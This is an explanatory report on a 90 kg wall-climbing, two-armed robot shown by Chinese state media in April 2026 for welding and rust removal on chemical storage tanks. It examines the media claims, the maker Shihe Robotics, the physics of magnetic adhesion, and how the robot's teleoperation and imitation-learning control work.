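# China's wall-climbing humanoid robot for welding and rust removal on chemical storage tanks

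## What was put into service in April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Chinese state television showed a wall-climbing robot with two jointed arms on a magnetic base, weighing about 90 kg in total. The broadcaster announced that the robot had gone into use in dangerous workplaces, where it could weld, look for flaws and remove rust in place of people. Chemical plants and oil terminals store liquids in upright steel tanks that can stand tens of metres high, and workers do much of the welding, rust removal and inspection on the tank walls from ropes or scaffolding. Engineers have long built wheeled or tracked crawlers that hold themselves to the steel and take over parts of this work, but these usually carry a single tool.

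The April coverage seems to go back to one round of filming by China Central Television (CCTV), which documented a demonstration of the robot. CCTV+, its agency for foreign broadcasters, offered an 85-second clip, *China deploys embodied AI robots in high-risk environment operations* (2026), with a list of shots: the robot at work, workers operating it, an interview, and the robot at work again. CCTV+ did not specify the task in any shot, so it is unclear from the list whether the arms held a torch, a grinder or nothing. CGTN, CCTV's international channel, reported that the robot "demonstrated its ability to operate on vertical metal surfaces" at a construction site for a large chemical storage tank. The fullest version is the Chinese script, which Huanqiu, the Global Times's Chinese site, reposted as *我国特种机器人迈上具身智能新台阶*. In it, the reporter, Gu Junling, describes the robot on the vertical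 wall, then takes over the remote control while wearing VR glasses, and the robot's arms copy the reporter's arm movements.

Nobody named the tank's owner, the day the robot started work there or the number of robots on the site, or gave a length of weld or an area of cleaned steel. The claim that the tank robot is "in service" therefore depends on CCTV's report. In June the maker, a Chinese company called Shihe Robotics, described the robot's status more modestly, as engineering prototypes, small batches and demonstration projects with selected customers, according to *依托海量场景数据，史河机器人打造具身智能特种机器人* (2026), a business article on the portal NetEase (网易).

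Pu Xiao, whom CCTV introduced as the head of development, gave figures for the training data behind the robot's AI model, which cover all of the team's robots. Pu said that together they had worked for over 100,000 hours, travelled 22,500 km and treated more than 5,000 square kilometres. The last two figures can't both be right. Dividing the area by the distance gives a working strip 222 metres wide, which is far too wide for machines that a person could stand next to. An area of 5 square kilometres would give a strip 22 cm wide, about the width of a cleaning tool, so the stated area may be too large by a factor of a thousand. Pu also compared the area to two and a half times the city of Shenzhen, so the figure wasn't just a misprint in the subtitles. The hours and the distance are consistent with each other, giving an average speed of 225 metres an hour.

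CGTN's shorter item, *China deploys embodied AI robots for high-risk tasks* (2026), places the robot in Tangshan, a city in Hebei province in north China. CGTN's longer item names no town. CCTV+ also datelined its clip Tangshan, and the Chinese broadcast credits local crews from Tangshan and its port district, Caofeidian. However, that broadcast also covered an undersea-cable robot and a grain-levelling robot, and the Caofeidian crew may have filmed one of those. Tangshan therefore seems a safe conclusion, but any more exact location would be a guess.

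### How a tank goes up, and who has to climb it

A tank wall is too large to roll in one piece, so builders assemble it from rectangular steel plates. A workshop bends each plate to the radius of the tank. On site, welders join the plates end to end into rings, called courses, which are stacked to form the wall. The wall therefore has short vertical seams within each ring and long horizontal seams between rings. A tank 40 m across and 20 m high, made of plates 10 m long and 2.5 m high, has eight rings of about thirteen plates each. Its vertical seams total some 260 m and its seven horizontal seams 880 m. The outside of the wall has about 2,500 square metres of steel to clean and paint.

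The plates are thickest at the bottom of the wall, where the liquid's pressure is greatest. The pressure stretches the steel around the tank's circumference, so the plates need a thickness of roughly *t* = *ρghR*/*σ*, where *ρ* is the density of the liquid, *g* the acceleration of gravity, *h* the depth, *R* the radius of the tank and *σ* the safe stress for the steel. For water in the example tank and a safe stress of 180 megapascals, the required thickness is about 22 mm at the foot of the wall. Near the top, a few millimetres would hold the liquid, but builders use somewhat more to keep the wall stiff.

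How much of the welding happens high up depends on the order in which builders assemble the tank. If they start at the bottom and add rings upward, the welders work higher as the wall rises. If they build the top ring first, jack it up and fit the next ring underneath, they join most of the seams near the ground. Neither CCTV nor CGTN reported which method the crew in Tangshan used. With the jacking method, a climbing robot is less useful for welding during construction than for later inspection, help with painting, or repairs.

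Those later jobs do put people at height. Paint only lasts on clean steel, so workers must remove rust and loose scale before the first coat and again each time the coating ages. Seams need checking because a flaw can grow into a leak. *높은 석유 탱크도 스파이더맨처럼 '척척'...中 3D 업종, 로봇이 대신한다* (2026), a Korean-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes workers hanging from safety ropes on the outer walls of petrochemical tanks. In Xinhua's English-language report *China's embodied AI robots take on high-risk industrial frontiers* (2026), Xu Huayang, the founder of Shihe Robotics, describes these workers as hanging "for hours, battered by wind and sun, choking on dust". According to Xu, China's national standard counts anything above two metres as work at height, which covers nine tenths of the surface of a 20 m wall. Work on the inner wall adds the hazards of a closed space and usually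 needs scaffolding too.

### The machine, part by part

The lower half is a flat chassis with wheels and magnets. The magnets press the wheels against the steel, and friction keeps the machine from sliding down. CCTV's reporter claimed that the robot could keep moving and working with an adult hanging from it. The Jiangxi provincial newspaper 江西日报 reported a more specific figure in July, after visiting a factory where a machine of the same weight was clinging to a test wall more than ten metres high. The factory's manager put the extra load at 150 kg of tools (*半年销售额破亿，订单排到11月！探秘九江“钢铁蜘蛛侠”智造工厂*, 2026).

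An upper body with two arms sits on the chassis. CGTN, Xinhua and CCTV's Chinese script all count 15 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move, usually one per joint. An elbow that only bends has one, and a wrist that bends and twists has two. The sources disagree about where the 15 are. Xinhua gives them all to the arms, which would be odd, since two equal arms can't split 15 joints evenly. The CCTV script on Huanqiu resolves this by giving 15 for the whole body and 12 for the arms, hence six in each. Six is the smallest number that lets an arm bring a tool to any point within reach and hold it there at any angle, because position and orientation each take three numbers to specify. A human arm has seven, which is why people can move an elbow while the hand stays still. CCTV doesn't explain the other three joints, which might turn a waist or a head.

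The arms end in exchangeable tools, or end-effectors. Reports mention grinders, welding torches, spray heads and flaw-detection probes. CGTN described one hand grinding while the other welds, and Xinhua described one welding while the other scans for flaws. Both reports describe what the robot can do, without giving a site or a date. Workers change the tools by hand, at least on the factory floor, where visitors from 江西日报 watched a worker unclip a rust-removal module and snap on a spraying module in under three minutes. On a tank, someone would first have to bring the robot within reach.

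The robot draws power through a cable and has no battery, so it can in principle work all day, but the cable limits how far it can go and adds weight as it climbs. The cable's length hasn't been made public, nor have the robot's dimensions, driving speed or arm reach.

CCTV described the robot as having a humanoid upper half and a wheeled magnetic base. It rolls up the wall, although Xinhua wrote of a silver figure that "walks with ease." Calling such a machine a humanoid is a loose but common use of the word. *从世界机器人大会看具身智能* (2025), a report on that year's World Robot Conference in Beijing, lists among the points of agreement there that engineers should not imitate people for its own sake, and that the better "humanoids" often have wheels. Wheels are hardly a compromise on a steel wall, since a walking robot would have to break and remake its grip at every step.

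The machine is also labelled embodied AI, which means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. The body need not look human. *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望*, a Chinese review by 徐, 郭 and colleagues, includes fixed, wheeled, legged, flying and underwater machines under the term.

### Who makes it

Neither CCTV nor CGTN named the manufacturer in April. On 6 May, Xinhua identified it as RobotPlusPlus, the English name of Shihe Robotics, with Xu as founder and chief executive. Xinhua's report matches the April coverage on the robot's weight, arms, list of tools and 100,000 hours of data, and the June article on 网易 presents the CCTV broadcast as coverage of Shihe's new product.

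Xu founded the company in September 2015 to make a small all-in-one computer, a project that an industrial investor soon bought. In 2017, the day after he finished his doctorate at Tsinghua University, he rented an office nearby and turned to robots for work at height. He tells the story in 网易's *10 年机器人老兵* (2026), an interview by the technology outlet GeekPark. The team washed columns at Beijing South railway station and climbed wind-turbine towers in Xinjiang before it settled on stripping rust from ships with high-pressure water. Nobody wanted to buy the first prototype, so the company rented its machines out, then rented them with operators, and eventually took on whole rust-removal contracts. By June 2026 it claimed to hold more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market for ship rust-removal robots and to have worked on over 10,000 ships and around a thousand tanks.

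Shihe came to humanoids late. When Tesla presented its Optimus robot in 2022, Xu was tempted but held back because he thought such machines would find no real use for some time. GeekPark also reports that Shihe builds robot bodies and leaves the underlying "brain" to others, which seems inconsistent with Pu's boast on CCTV about China's largest AI model for special-purpose robots.

Sources disagree on where the company is based. Xinhua places it in Zhejiang province. DoNews' *史河机器人完成数亿元C轮融资* (2026), a notice about a July funding round of several hundred million yuan, places a company of the same name in Shenzhen, but the notice deserves little weight because, according to its disclaimer, an AI model wrote it. The factory that 江西日报 visited belongs to a third firm, Jiujiang Shihe Technology in Jiangxi, and Xu's first office for the robot business was in Beijing. A group with several registered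 subsidiaries would explain these differences, and Chinese manufacturers often set up a local company wherever they open a plant. It is unknown which company built the robot on the tank in Tangshan.

One report credits the robot to a different company, which is harder to reconcile. On 28 July CCTV's parent group opened a robot exhibition in Beijing and showed a wall-climbing robot with the same two arms, 90 kg figure and 100,000 hours of training data. In *国内首个"飞檐走壁"具身智能特种机器人亮相央视*, on the technology site IT168, 钟 (2026) credited both this robot and a six-armed factory robot from the same show to Sazhi, a Shanghai company. *Seis brazos a la vez, soldando en paredes verticales* (2026), a report on the same opening from China.org.cn's Spanish site, credits only the six-armed robot to a Shanghai firm, iSAGEBOT, and gives no maker for the climber. Most likely IT168 mistakenly credited one company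 with two neighbouring exhibits. Less than two weeks before the exhibition opened, Gu Junling, the reporter from April, had again presented a robot of this description in 央视新闻's *联播一瞬丨垂直墙面飞檐走壁！具身智能特种机器人登场* (2026), a short clip that mentions no company, site or results.

Some English-language pages wrongly call the tank robot Nengzai No. 1, which is the name of a humanoid that works in a car factory. That robot started work on 27 March 2026 on a battery line for the Buick Electra E7 at the carmaker SAIC Motor, according to Wang's (2026) China Daily report, *First embodied intelligent humanoid robot starts working on mass production line*. i-HLS's *A Robot That Climbs Walls to Do Dangerous Jobs* uses the name for the wall climber and cites the website Interesting Engineering. El.kz's *First humanoid robot with embodied intelligence for high-risk tasks enters service* retells a story from the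 same website but treats the two as separate robots, describing the car-factory one in a closing paragraph about an earlier milestone, so i-HLS probably merged them.

### First of what?

CGTN called the tank robot China's "first embodied intelligent humanoid robot" to go into operation for high-risk industrial tasks. CCTV's Chinese report instead called it the country's first embodied-AI special-purpose robot, a Chinese industry category for machines that work in dangerous or extreme places, and used "humanoid" only to describe the upper body. Neither CCTV+ nor Xinhua's May report called it a first. By July, 江西日报 was making a narrower claim, that it was the first such robot in China for ships.

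CGTN's version of the claim is the weakest. A month before the broadcast, eHangzhou's *Beyond spectacles, humanoid robots exploring wider applications* (2026) described the general manager of another firm, Xingjie Innovation Robotics, as the maker of humanoids already deployed in chemical parks. CGTN's claim could still be true if those robots only greeted visitors, but CGTN doesn't seem to have made that distinction. CCTV's version is weakened by its own earlier reporting. In May 2025 its news service, in a text that Huanqiu reposted, described an explosion-proof humanoid from the Nanjing firm Tianchuang, with exchangeable tools, remote control by VR and some ability to work on its own in familiar surroundings. That robot was intended for future use in hazardous places, so CCTV can still say that Shihe's was the first to be at work. The April script's claim that nobody in China had applied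 embodied AI to a special-purpose robot before is harder to support.

A narrower claim is more defensible, that this is the first Chinese machine to combine two human-like arms and a trained AI model on a magnetic wall-climbing base. No report from before April 2026 contradicts it, but no ministry, standards body or outside engineer has confirmed it. The evidence for the AI part is thin, since the reporter was moving the arms in the only part of the April broadcast that explains who controlled them.

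## Holding a 90 kg robot on a vertical steel wall

The arms are useful only if the base stays on the wall. A magnet pulls the robot towards the steel, at a right angle to gravity, so friction between the wheels and the wall has to support the robot's weight. The harder the wheels press against the wall, the more weight friction can support.

### Sliding and tipping

The most friction a tyre can provide is the pressing force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, *μ*, a number that depends on the two surfaces. On a vertical wall gravity adds nothing to the pressing force, so the magnets have to supply all of it. A robot of weight *W* stays put if its magnetic force *F* satisfies

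*F* ≥ *W*/*μ*.

*Development of a Steel Bridge Climbing Robot* (2018) applies this condition to a robot that drives on roller chains, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 to 0.8. Its design rule, a magnetic force of at least 2.5 times the robot's weight, uses the 0.4 figure. The rule is correct for a vertical wall but slightly too low for an overhang, where gravity also pulls the robot off the surface. By the paper's formula for climbing underneath a slope, the required force peaks at about 2.7 times the weight when the surface leans about 22° past vertical, as parts of a ship's hull do.

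The tank robot reportedly weighs 90 kg, and the factory manager in Jiangxi mentioned 150 kg of tools, which brings the total weight to about 2.35 kN. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, which is plausible for rubber on dry painted steel, the magnets must pull with 4.7 kN. A safety factor of 2 raises that to 9.4 kN, roughly the weight of a small car. Shihe Robotics hasn't published the real magnetic force, so the table shows only what magnets of this strength could hold.

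| Condition | Magnetic force | *μ* | Mass that friction can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry wall, full magnetic force | 9.4 kN | 0.5 | 480 kg |
| Slippery wall, full magnetic force | 9.4 kN | 0.3 | 288 kg |
| Dry wall, magnetic force down 80% | 1.9 kN | 0.5 | 96 kg |
| Slippery wall, magnetic force down 80% | 1.9 kN | 0.3 | 58 kg |

The loaded robot, at 240 kg, still holds on a slippery wall, but its safety factor drops to 1.2, from 2 on dry steel. If the magnets lose 80% of their force, the loaded robot slides even on dry steel. With the same loss, the 90 kg robot without its load would barely stay up on a dry wall.

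The robot can also tip backwards. Its centre of mass lies some distance *d* out from the wall, so its weight tends to rotate it about the lower wheels and peel the upper ones off. If the magnets pull equally at the upper and lower wheels, and the wheels are a distance *L* apart, the upper wheels stay on the steel as long as

*F* ≥ 2*Wd*/*L*.

Only the ratio of *d* to *L* matters here, which is why climbing robots tend to be long and flat. *Automated Robotic Monitoring and Inspection of Steel Structures and Bridges* (2017), which describes a small four-wheeled inspection robot, recommends reducing this ratio or the weight if the magnets are too weak. A humanoid upper body increases the ratio because it puts mass further from the wall.

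If the wheels are 0.8 m apart and all the weight is centred 0.3 m from the wall (both figures are guesses), the loaded robot needs 1.8 kN of adhesion to avoid tipping, well below the 4.7 kN it needs to avoid sliding. Moving the 150 kg load out to 0.8 m, which is harsher than anything the arms are likely to do, doubles the tipping requirement to 3.6 kN, still less than the sliding requirement. But when the robot turns to drive sideways around the tank, its resistance to tipping depends on the width of the chassis instead of its length. With wheels 0.5 m apart, the same load needs 5.8 kN, which exceeds the sliding requirement. A narrow two-armed robot could therefore be less safe driving sideways than driving up the wall.

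### Permanent magnets or electromagnets

An electromagnet holds only while current flows. The tank robot gets its power through a cable, so if it used plain electromagnets, it would fall off the wall if the cable was damaged or a breaker tripped. A permanent magnet keeps pulling during a power cut because it needs no current.

News reports are unclear about which kind of magnet the robot has. In April, CGTN (2026) attributed the hold to "electromagnetic adhesion" in one item, but a shorter item published the same day mentioned only "magnetic wall-climbing capability". CCTV+'s *China-Embodied AI/Specialized Robots* (2026), the script for foreign broadcasters, uses the same phrase. In May, Xinhua described a "magnetically adhered chassis", and in July, IT168 used the Chinese words for both "magnetic" and "electromagnetic" in one short article.

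The maker's other machines are better evidence. In The Robot Report's *RobotPlusPlus launches HighMate C20 cargo hold cleaning robot* (2024), the company says its robots for steel surfaces use permanent magnets and its others use suction. ROBOT++'s undated export catalogue, *Empowering humans with robots*, describes the crawler for explosive areas as a "permanent magnet wall-climbing robot" and offers no chassis with electromagnets. The tank robot almost certainly uses permanent magnets too, and "electromagnetic" was probably a loose word for "magnetic".

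Permanent magnets keep gripping the wall when the power fails, but the robot can still roll down if its wheels turn. On wheels of 10 cm radius, the weight of the loaded robot would exert a combined torque of 235 newton-metres, which unpowered motors may not resist. The drive needs brakes that close when the power fails, or gears that the weight can't turn backwards, and it is unknown which the tank robot has. Fall-arrest lines are a separate safeguard.

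Permanent magnets cannot be switched off, so lifting the robot in the example straight off the steel would take more than 9.4 kN. Strong magnets also make driving harder, because the force that holds the robot also resists its movement. Huang, Li and colleagues (2018) describe this as the bottleneck of magnetic climbing in *Researches on a Wall-Climbing Robot Based on Electromagnetic Adsorption*. They fixed electromagnets in their robot's drive belts and switched them on and off in turn, so that each magnet pulls only when needed, but this makes the robot dependent on a power supply.

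Electro-permanent magnets avoid part of this trade-off. A pulse of current turns the magnet's external pull on or off by changing the magnetisation of part of it, and the magnet then stays in that state without power. *High-Load-Density Electro-Permanent Magnetic Foot* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a foot with such a magnet and force feedback, built for a four-legged climbing robot. A four-legged robot from KAIST, a South Korean university, uses electro-permanent feet to climb walls at 0.7 metres a second and step over obstacles 5 cm high, but it weighs only 8 kg. A legged robot has to release its feet at every step, whereas a wheeled robot doesn't need to switch its magnets if its motors can overcome the drag.

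### What weakens the grip

Magnetic force falls quickly with distance. In the simplest calculation, which ignores stray field, the pull of a magnet of thickness *m* across a gap *g* is proportional to (*m*/(*m* + *g*))². If a magnet 20 mm thick normally sits 5 mm from the steel, a 0.3 mm coat of paint reduces its pull by about 2%, and 2 mm of rust scale reduces it by 14%. A weld ridge that lifts the magnet by 3 mm reduces it by 20%. Real losses are larger because more of the field strays as the gap widens.

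None of these alone would bring down the robot in the example, but their effects add up, so a safety factor of 2 leaves less margin than it seems to. On a slippery wall with a friction coefficient of 0.3, an extra 3 mm gap under all the magnets reduces the mass that friction can hold from 288 kg to about 230 kg, and the loaded robot slides.

Adding material to the tyres to improve friction can also widen the gap between the magnets and the steel, which weakens their pull. The bridge robot in *Automated Robotic Monitoring and Inspection of Steel Structures and Bridges* has magnets inside its wheels, and each wheel pulled with a force equal to the weight of 14 kg. A thin layer of cloth around the wheel, added for friction, cut this to about 6 kg. The cloth would have to multiply the coefficient of friction by 2.3 for the wheel to grip as well as it did without it.

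Another weakness of magnetic wheels is that their pull varies as they roll. 张, 宾 and colleagues (2026) simulated wheels made of several magnets for a robot that inspects boiler tubes in *基于Maxwell的爬壁机器人磁轮磁吸力特性分析*. The pull was 5 to 20% stronger when a joint between two magnets faced the steel than when the middle of a magnet did, so a designer has to plan for the position with the weakest pull.

Curvature also changes the gap. If a rigid chassis with wheels 0.8 m apart drives around the inside of a tank of 20 m radius, the curve adds 4 mm to the gap at the middle of the chassis. At a radius of 8 m it adds 10 mm, enough to halve the pull of a magnet mounted there. On the outside of the tank, the wall bulges towards the chassis and the magnet may scrape the steel. Designers can put the magnets next to the wheels or hinge the chassis. *Design and Analysis on an Adaptive Wall-climbing Robot Structure*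 (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose adapting parts are separate from its body. It got onto walls with a radius of only 0.46 m, but carried just 7.2 kg on a vertical wall.

Hu and colleagues also examined wall thickness, which matters because thin steel can carry only a limited magnetic field. Tank walls are thinnest near the top, so the grip may be weakest where a fall would be longest and the robot has to hold up the most cable. At an assumed 1 kg per metre, 20 m of cable adds 20 kg and requires another 0.4 kN of magnetic force at a friction coefficient of 0.5. Water or vacuum hoses would weigh more.

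The tools also push the robot away from the wall. One of the maker's brushing robots presses on the steel with up to 100 newtons, according to ROBOT++. If each of the tank robot's arms did the same at a point 1 m above the lower wheels, the magnets would need about 0.5 kN more force to prevent tipping, which is a modest increase. High-pressure water pushes harder, and the pressures and flows in the catalogue imply a recoil of about 130 to 670 newtons for the maker's water-jet crawlers. This excludes the suction of the vacuum system, which counteracts the recoil. Stronger magnets would withstand all these forces, but they add weight and drag, and their field can disturb a welding arc.

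### Payload, obstacles and curves

The catalogue doesn't include the tank robot, but it does cover several crawlers of about the same weight.

| Model in the ROBOT++ catalogue | Weight | Maximum load | Highest obstacle | Tightest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighMate V40, water jet | 91 kg | 150 kg | 18 mm | 7.5 m |
| HighMate V45, water jet, hinged | 97 kg | 120 kg | 18 mm | 4 m |
| HighMate Ex, for explosive areas | 100 kg | 120 kg | under 15 mm | 8 m |
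| HighMate C10, for cargo holds | 91 kg | 50 kg | corners of 120° or more | not given |
| HighMate B50, grinder | 39 kg | not given | under 5 mm | 6 m |
| P40, bare platform | 80 kg | 150 kg | not given | 7.5 m |
| P30, bare platform | 65 kg | 80 kg | not given | 5 m |

Machines of equal weight differ by a factor of three in the load they can carry, so the tank robot's capacity can't be reliably estimated from its 90 kg weight. Xinhua said it could carry the weight of an adult, perhaps 70 or 80 kg, and IT168 wrote of loads far beyond the robot's own weight. The only exact figure is the 150 kg in 江西日报, and it may belong to a different machine. The newspaper described a robot of about 90 kg grinding a test wall and didn't mention arms. The 90 kg weight and 150 kg load almost exactly match those of the HighMate V40, an ordinary crawler.

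The catalogue's platforms also cast doubt on the 150 kg payload. The platform that carries 150 kg weighs 80 kg, which would leave only 10 kg of the robot's 90 kg for two arms, their mountings and the rest of the upper body. The 65 kg platform would leave a more believable 25 kg, but it carries only 80 kg, including the upper body. Unless Shihe has built a much lighter chassis, the tank robot probably carries well under 150 kg of tools. The worked example would then overstate the weight, but the lower payload would matter little for the work because grinders and welding torches are light.

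A load of 150 kg is still plausible for the V40. Zhejiang University reports that its 72 kg rust-removal robot can carry over 100 kg. Team member Song Wei says the difficulty is getting strong magnetism from a light magnet. Zhao (2025), in *Design of permanent magnet adsorption*, calculated that each magnet on a tracked rust-removal robot needed to pull with a force of 800 newtons. A dozen such magnets would supply the 9.4 kN in the example.

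A clearance of 15 to 18 mm is plenty for ordinary weld seams, which usually rise a few millimetres above the plate, but crossing one still disturbs the robot. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Force Analysis and Motion Control*, simulated a magnetic bridge-inspection robot and found that its speed fluctuated briefly at each weld and that it pitched more as its load increased. That pitching would move the tool if the robot were welding or scanning at the time. The small grinding robot can only cross obstacles under 5 mm high, which leaves little margin for a rough seam. Pipe connections and stiffening rings stick out much further than any machine in the table can cross, so a crawler has to go round them or start again on the other side.

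Other manufacturers have similar limits. BlastOne's *VertiDrive V400 WaterJet Closed-Circuit Robot* gives a maximum of 20 mm for a crawler with magnets that workers can set closer to or further from the steel. More clearance helps the crawler pass over bolts and welds but weakens its grip. *New mechanism to pass obstacles for magnetic climbing robots with high payload* describes a way to make this adjustment while the robot is moving, with one motor that both changes the magnetic force and lifts the wheels.

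The example tank in the previous section, with a radius of 20 m, curves gently enough for every machine in the table. A tank with a radius of 6 m would be too tightly curved for the V40 and the explosion-proof model, but not for the hinged V45.

### Turning a corner at Wudongde

The best account of how these problems arise on site is *翻越困住行业三十年的“直角”* (China Youth Daily, 2026), which covers a different robot, the 130 kg climbing robot RWTCbot. Engineers at the University of Science and Technology Beijing built it to remove rust from a crane more than 30 metres up and paint it, at the Wudongde hydropower plant in south-west China. The article follows the project from the tender in 2023 to delivery in November 2025.

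The robot had to drive over the right-angled edges of the crane's steel beams. As a magnetic wheel rolls over such an edge, it has much less steel beneath it to pull on, and the team found that the magnetic force fell by 80%. For a 130 kg robot and a friction coefficient of 0.5, holding on with the remaining fifth would take magnets rated at 12.8 kN, five times what the robot needs on a flat wall. It would then have to drive against that full force whenever it was on flat steel.

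Jiao Ran, one of the engineers, found the solution by thinking of someone who throws a hook over a wall and climbs the rope. The team put an extra magnet on a lifting mechanism in the middle of the robot. Before crossing an edge, the robot lowers this magnet onto the steel to stay attached while the wheels go over, then raises it. The engineers also added a freely turning joint and software to control the crossing. The work took more than a year and three prototypes.

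The robot then failed in ways that the factory tests hadn't revealed. Three or four days before a mid-term inspection, it could no longer get over the edge, although it had done so many times in a workshop in Tianjin. The cause was Yunnan's humid weather, which left dew on the steel in the mornings, and the rubber wheels had also worn smooth. The magnets were as strong as before, but the coefficient of friction had dropped, as in the second row of the table of magnetic forces. On another occasion, a crane had lifted the robot on its launching frame when their combined centre of mass shifted and the robot couldn't press itself against the steel, a failure closer to the tipping problem.

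Zhang Jianhua, who leads the team, says that light inspection robots could already turn right-angled corners, but no machine could do so while carrying grinding heads, spray nozzles and a heavy cable. China Youth Daily describes the right angle more broadly, as a problem that had troubled the industry worldwide for thirty years. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) also report in *A Magnetic Multi-Modal Wall-Climbing Robot with Configurable Switching* that ordinary wheeled and tracked climbers struggle at right-angled edges.

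This problem arises only if the robot has to drive from the floor onto the tank wall or over the rim. Shihe's catalogue gives a corner limit only for the cargo-hold robot, and that limit, 120°, rules out a right angle. It gives no figure for the tank robot, which was tested in the factory on a plain vertical wall. Dew and worn tyres are a more immediate concern, since tanks stand outdoors and the robot's grinding leaves dust on the steel it drives over.

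## Controlling the arms: remote operation and learned skills

网易's June article reports that Shihe Robotics still relied mainly on teleoperation, with an operator moving the robot's arms from a distance. The company was using recordings of this work to train a model that should later do most of the job itself. This admission deserves more weight than the praise elsewhere for the robot's AI, because the company had an incentive to present its new product as more independent.

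In Xinhua's May report, Xu calls a large AI model the robot's "brain", but he also says the robot copies the wrist movements of an operator in a control room. IT168 reported that the robot uses both a trained model and a remote-control system. 江西日报 reported that the robot could plan its own route and make decisions about kinds of rust it had never encountered. But in the demonstration its reporter watched, an operator sitting three metres from a mock-up of a tank controlled the grinding from a handheld terminal.

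These accounts are compatible if the AI interprets the camera images, for example by marking rust on a screen, while a person moves the arms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described embodied AI as a spectrum without a clear threshold, and judged that neither China nor the West had yet built a fully autonomous system of the kind some researchers imagine. The tank robot seems to be near the lower end of that spectrum, since no report describes its arms finishing a job on a real tank without an operator.

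### From the operator's wrist to the tool

Shihe hasn't described its control software, but any system that copies a wrist has to go through much the same steps. Cameras on the robot film the wall and the tool, and the operator sees the pictures in the VR glasses. Sensors track the operator's wrist and turn its position and orientation into six numbers. A computer then looks for joint angles that put the tool in the matching position, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For small movements it can use the equation

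Δ*x* = *J*Δ*q*,

where Δ*x* is the wanted change in the tool's six numbers and Δ*q* the change in the arm's six joint angles. *J* is a table of 36 numbers that describes how much each joint moves the tool, and it changes with the arm's posture. The computer inverts *J* to find the joint movements.

This stops working when the arm is fully stretched, because no joint can move the tool any further out. Just short of that point, a small movement of the operator's hand can require a very fast turn of the robot's elbow. The software has to slow or stop the arm, so it no longer follows the operator's hand.

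With six joints, the arm can usually reach a given tool position in only a few postures. Its elbow may therefore end up somewhere quite different from the operator's, perhaps close to the wall or the other arm. An operator watching the tool may not notice, so the software should check for collisions.

Many teleoperation systems also scale movements down. If 10 cm of hand movement becomes 2 cm at the tool, a hand tremor also shrinks by a factor of five. The operator's hand then reaches the end of its range sooner, so the operator has to disconnect briefly, move the hand back and reconnect. It is unknown whether the tank robot scales movements.

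The base also needs steering, but an operator guiding two arms has no hand free for it. The simplest solution is to park the robot, work on everything within reach, and then drive on. Grinding or welding while the base rolls would be faster for long seams, but any error in the base's movement carries over to the tool, so a 5 mm wheel slip also shifts the torch by 5 mm.

### Delay and the missing sense of touch

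Xinhua wrote of "millisecond-level response", and 江西日报 and 央视新闻 used similar phrases. None gave a number or specified which part of the loop the phrase covers. The times below are rough values for remote-control systems in general, not measurements of the tank robot.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the camera's next picture, at 30 a second | up to 33 ms |
| Compressing, sending and displaying the picture | 30 to 100 ms |
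| Operator noticing something and reacting | 200 to 250 ms |
| Tracking the wrist and calculating joint angles | 5 to 20 ms |
| Motors starting to move the arm | 10 to 50 ms |

The full loop takes roughly a quarter to nearly half a second, most of it in the operator's nervous system. "Millisecond-level" must therefore either describe only the last two steps or loosely mean that the operator notices no lag. The distance to the control room adds almost no delay, since a signal travels 100 m of cable in less than a microsecond.

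In 0.35 seconds, a welding torch moving at 5 mm a second travels 1.75 mm. An operator can cope with that by looking ahead along the seam. Touching the wall is harder, because the force rises as soon as the tool meets the steel. The extra force before the operator can react is about

Δ*F* = *kvT*,

where *k* is the combined stiffness of the arm and tool, *v* the speed of approach and *T* the delay. Take a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre and a cautious approach at 10 mm a second. After 0.35 seconds the arm is pressing with 175 newtons, well above the 100 newtons that one of Shihe's brushing robots applies at most. A controller on the robot that reacts within 2 milliseconds would limit the extra force to 1 newton. A response in milliseconds is therefore valuable here, provided that the robot itself senses the contact and reacts to it.

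Engineers can also make the arm behave like a soft spring. The operator then aims the tool at a point slightly behind the surface, and the arm presses in proportion to the distance it can't cover. At 2 newtons per millimetre, a target 20 mm behind the surface produces 40 newtons, and an error of 3.5 mm changes this by only 7 newtons. This suits grinding, but welding needs a stiff arm because the torch has to keep a precise distance from the steel without pressing on it. A robot that does both jobs needs to change its control settings when it changes tools.

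To regulate force, the robot has to measure it or estimate it from its motors. Liu Wuyue, the founder of a company that sells force and torque sensors, told China Securities Journal for *从踉跄学步到打破纪录* (2026) that a humanoid usually has 28 torque sensors in its joints and four larger sensors that measure force and torque in every direction. Shihe hasn't disclosed which of these sensors the tank robot has. The robot logs that 江西日报 saw in the factory recorded changes in torque, but the newspaper didn't specify whether these came from the arms or the wheels.

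Someone grinding by hand judges the pressure by feel and sound, but the picture in a remote operator's headset conveys neither. Motors in a hand controller can push back when the tool meets resistance, but delay can make the tool bounce against the wall. The operator feels the contact too late and has already pressed harder, so the controller pushes back strongly. The operator then pulls back, and the push continues for a moment after the tool has left the steel. Showing the force as a bar or arrow in the headset avoids this instability, but the operator then has to watch for something that a manual worker feels.

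### Learning from the operator

Shihe describes its model as an end-to-end vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "remove the rust around this seam", and outputs movements for the robot. 徐, 郭 and colleagues distinguish this end-to-end approach from layered systems, in which one model plans and another carries out the movements, and from world models, which predict how the surroundings will change.

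Model size matters for contact work because large models are slow. Xiao Haimo, an executive at a company that makes robot "brains", considers it great technical progress when a robot understands a request and starts to respond within two or three seconds, according to 虎嗅's *8个问题，聊透具身智能“真落地”* (2026). That figure is for conversation with users and includes speech recognition, so it doesn't apply directly to an arm. But a model that needs even half a second to choose a movement can't regulate the pressure of a grinder. It can choose where to grind, while a faster controller handles the contact.

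Shihe plans to train its model first by imitation learning. The cameras record what the robot sees, and the control system records what the operator does. The network then predicts the operator's next movement from the picture, and training reduces the average of

‖*a* − *π*(*o*)‖²,

where *o* is what the robot observed, *a* is what the operator did and *π*(*o*) is the network's prediction.

Remote control makes these recordings harder to use. Each of the operator's movements responds to what happened a third of a second earlier, so pairing it with the current picture teaches the network the wrong timing. An operator who can't feel the tool's contact also can't demonstrate a delicate touch. Force sensors on the arm could record how hard the tool pressed, but the operator would have been guessing how hard to press.

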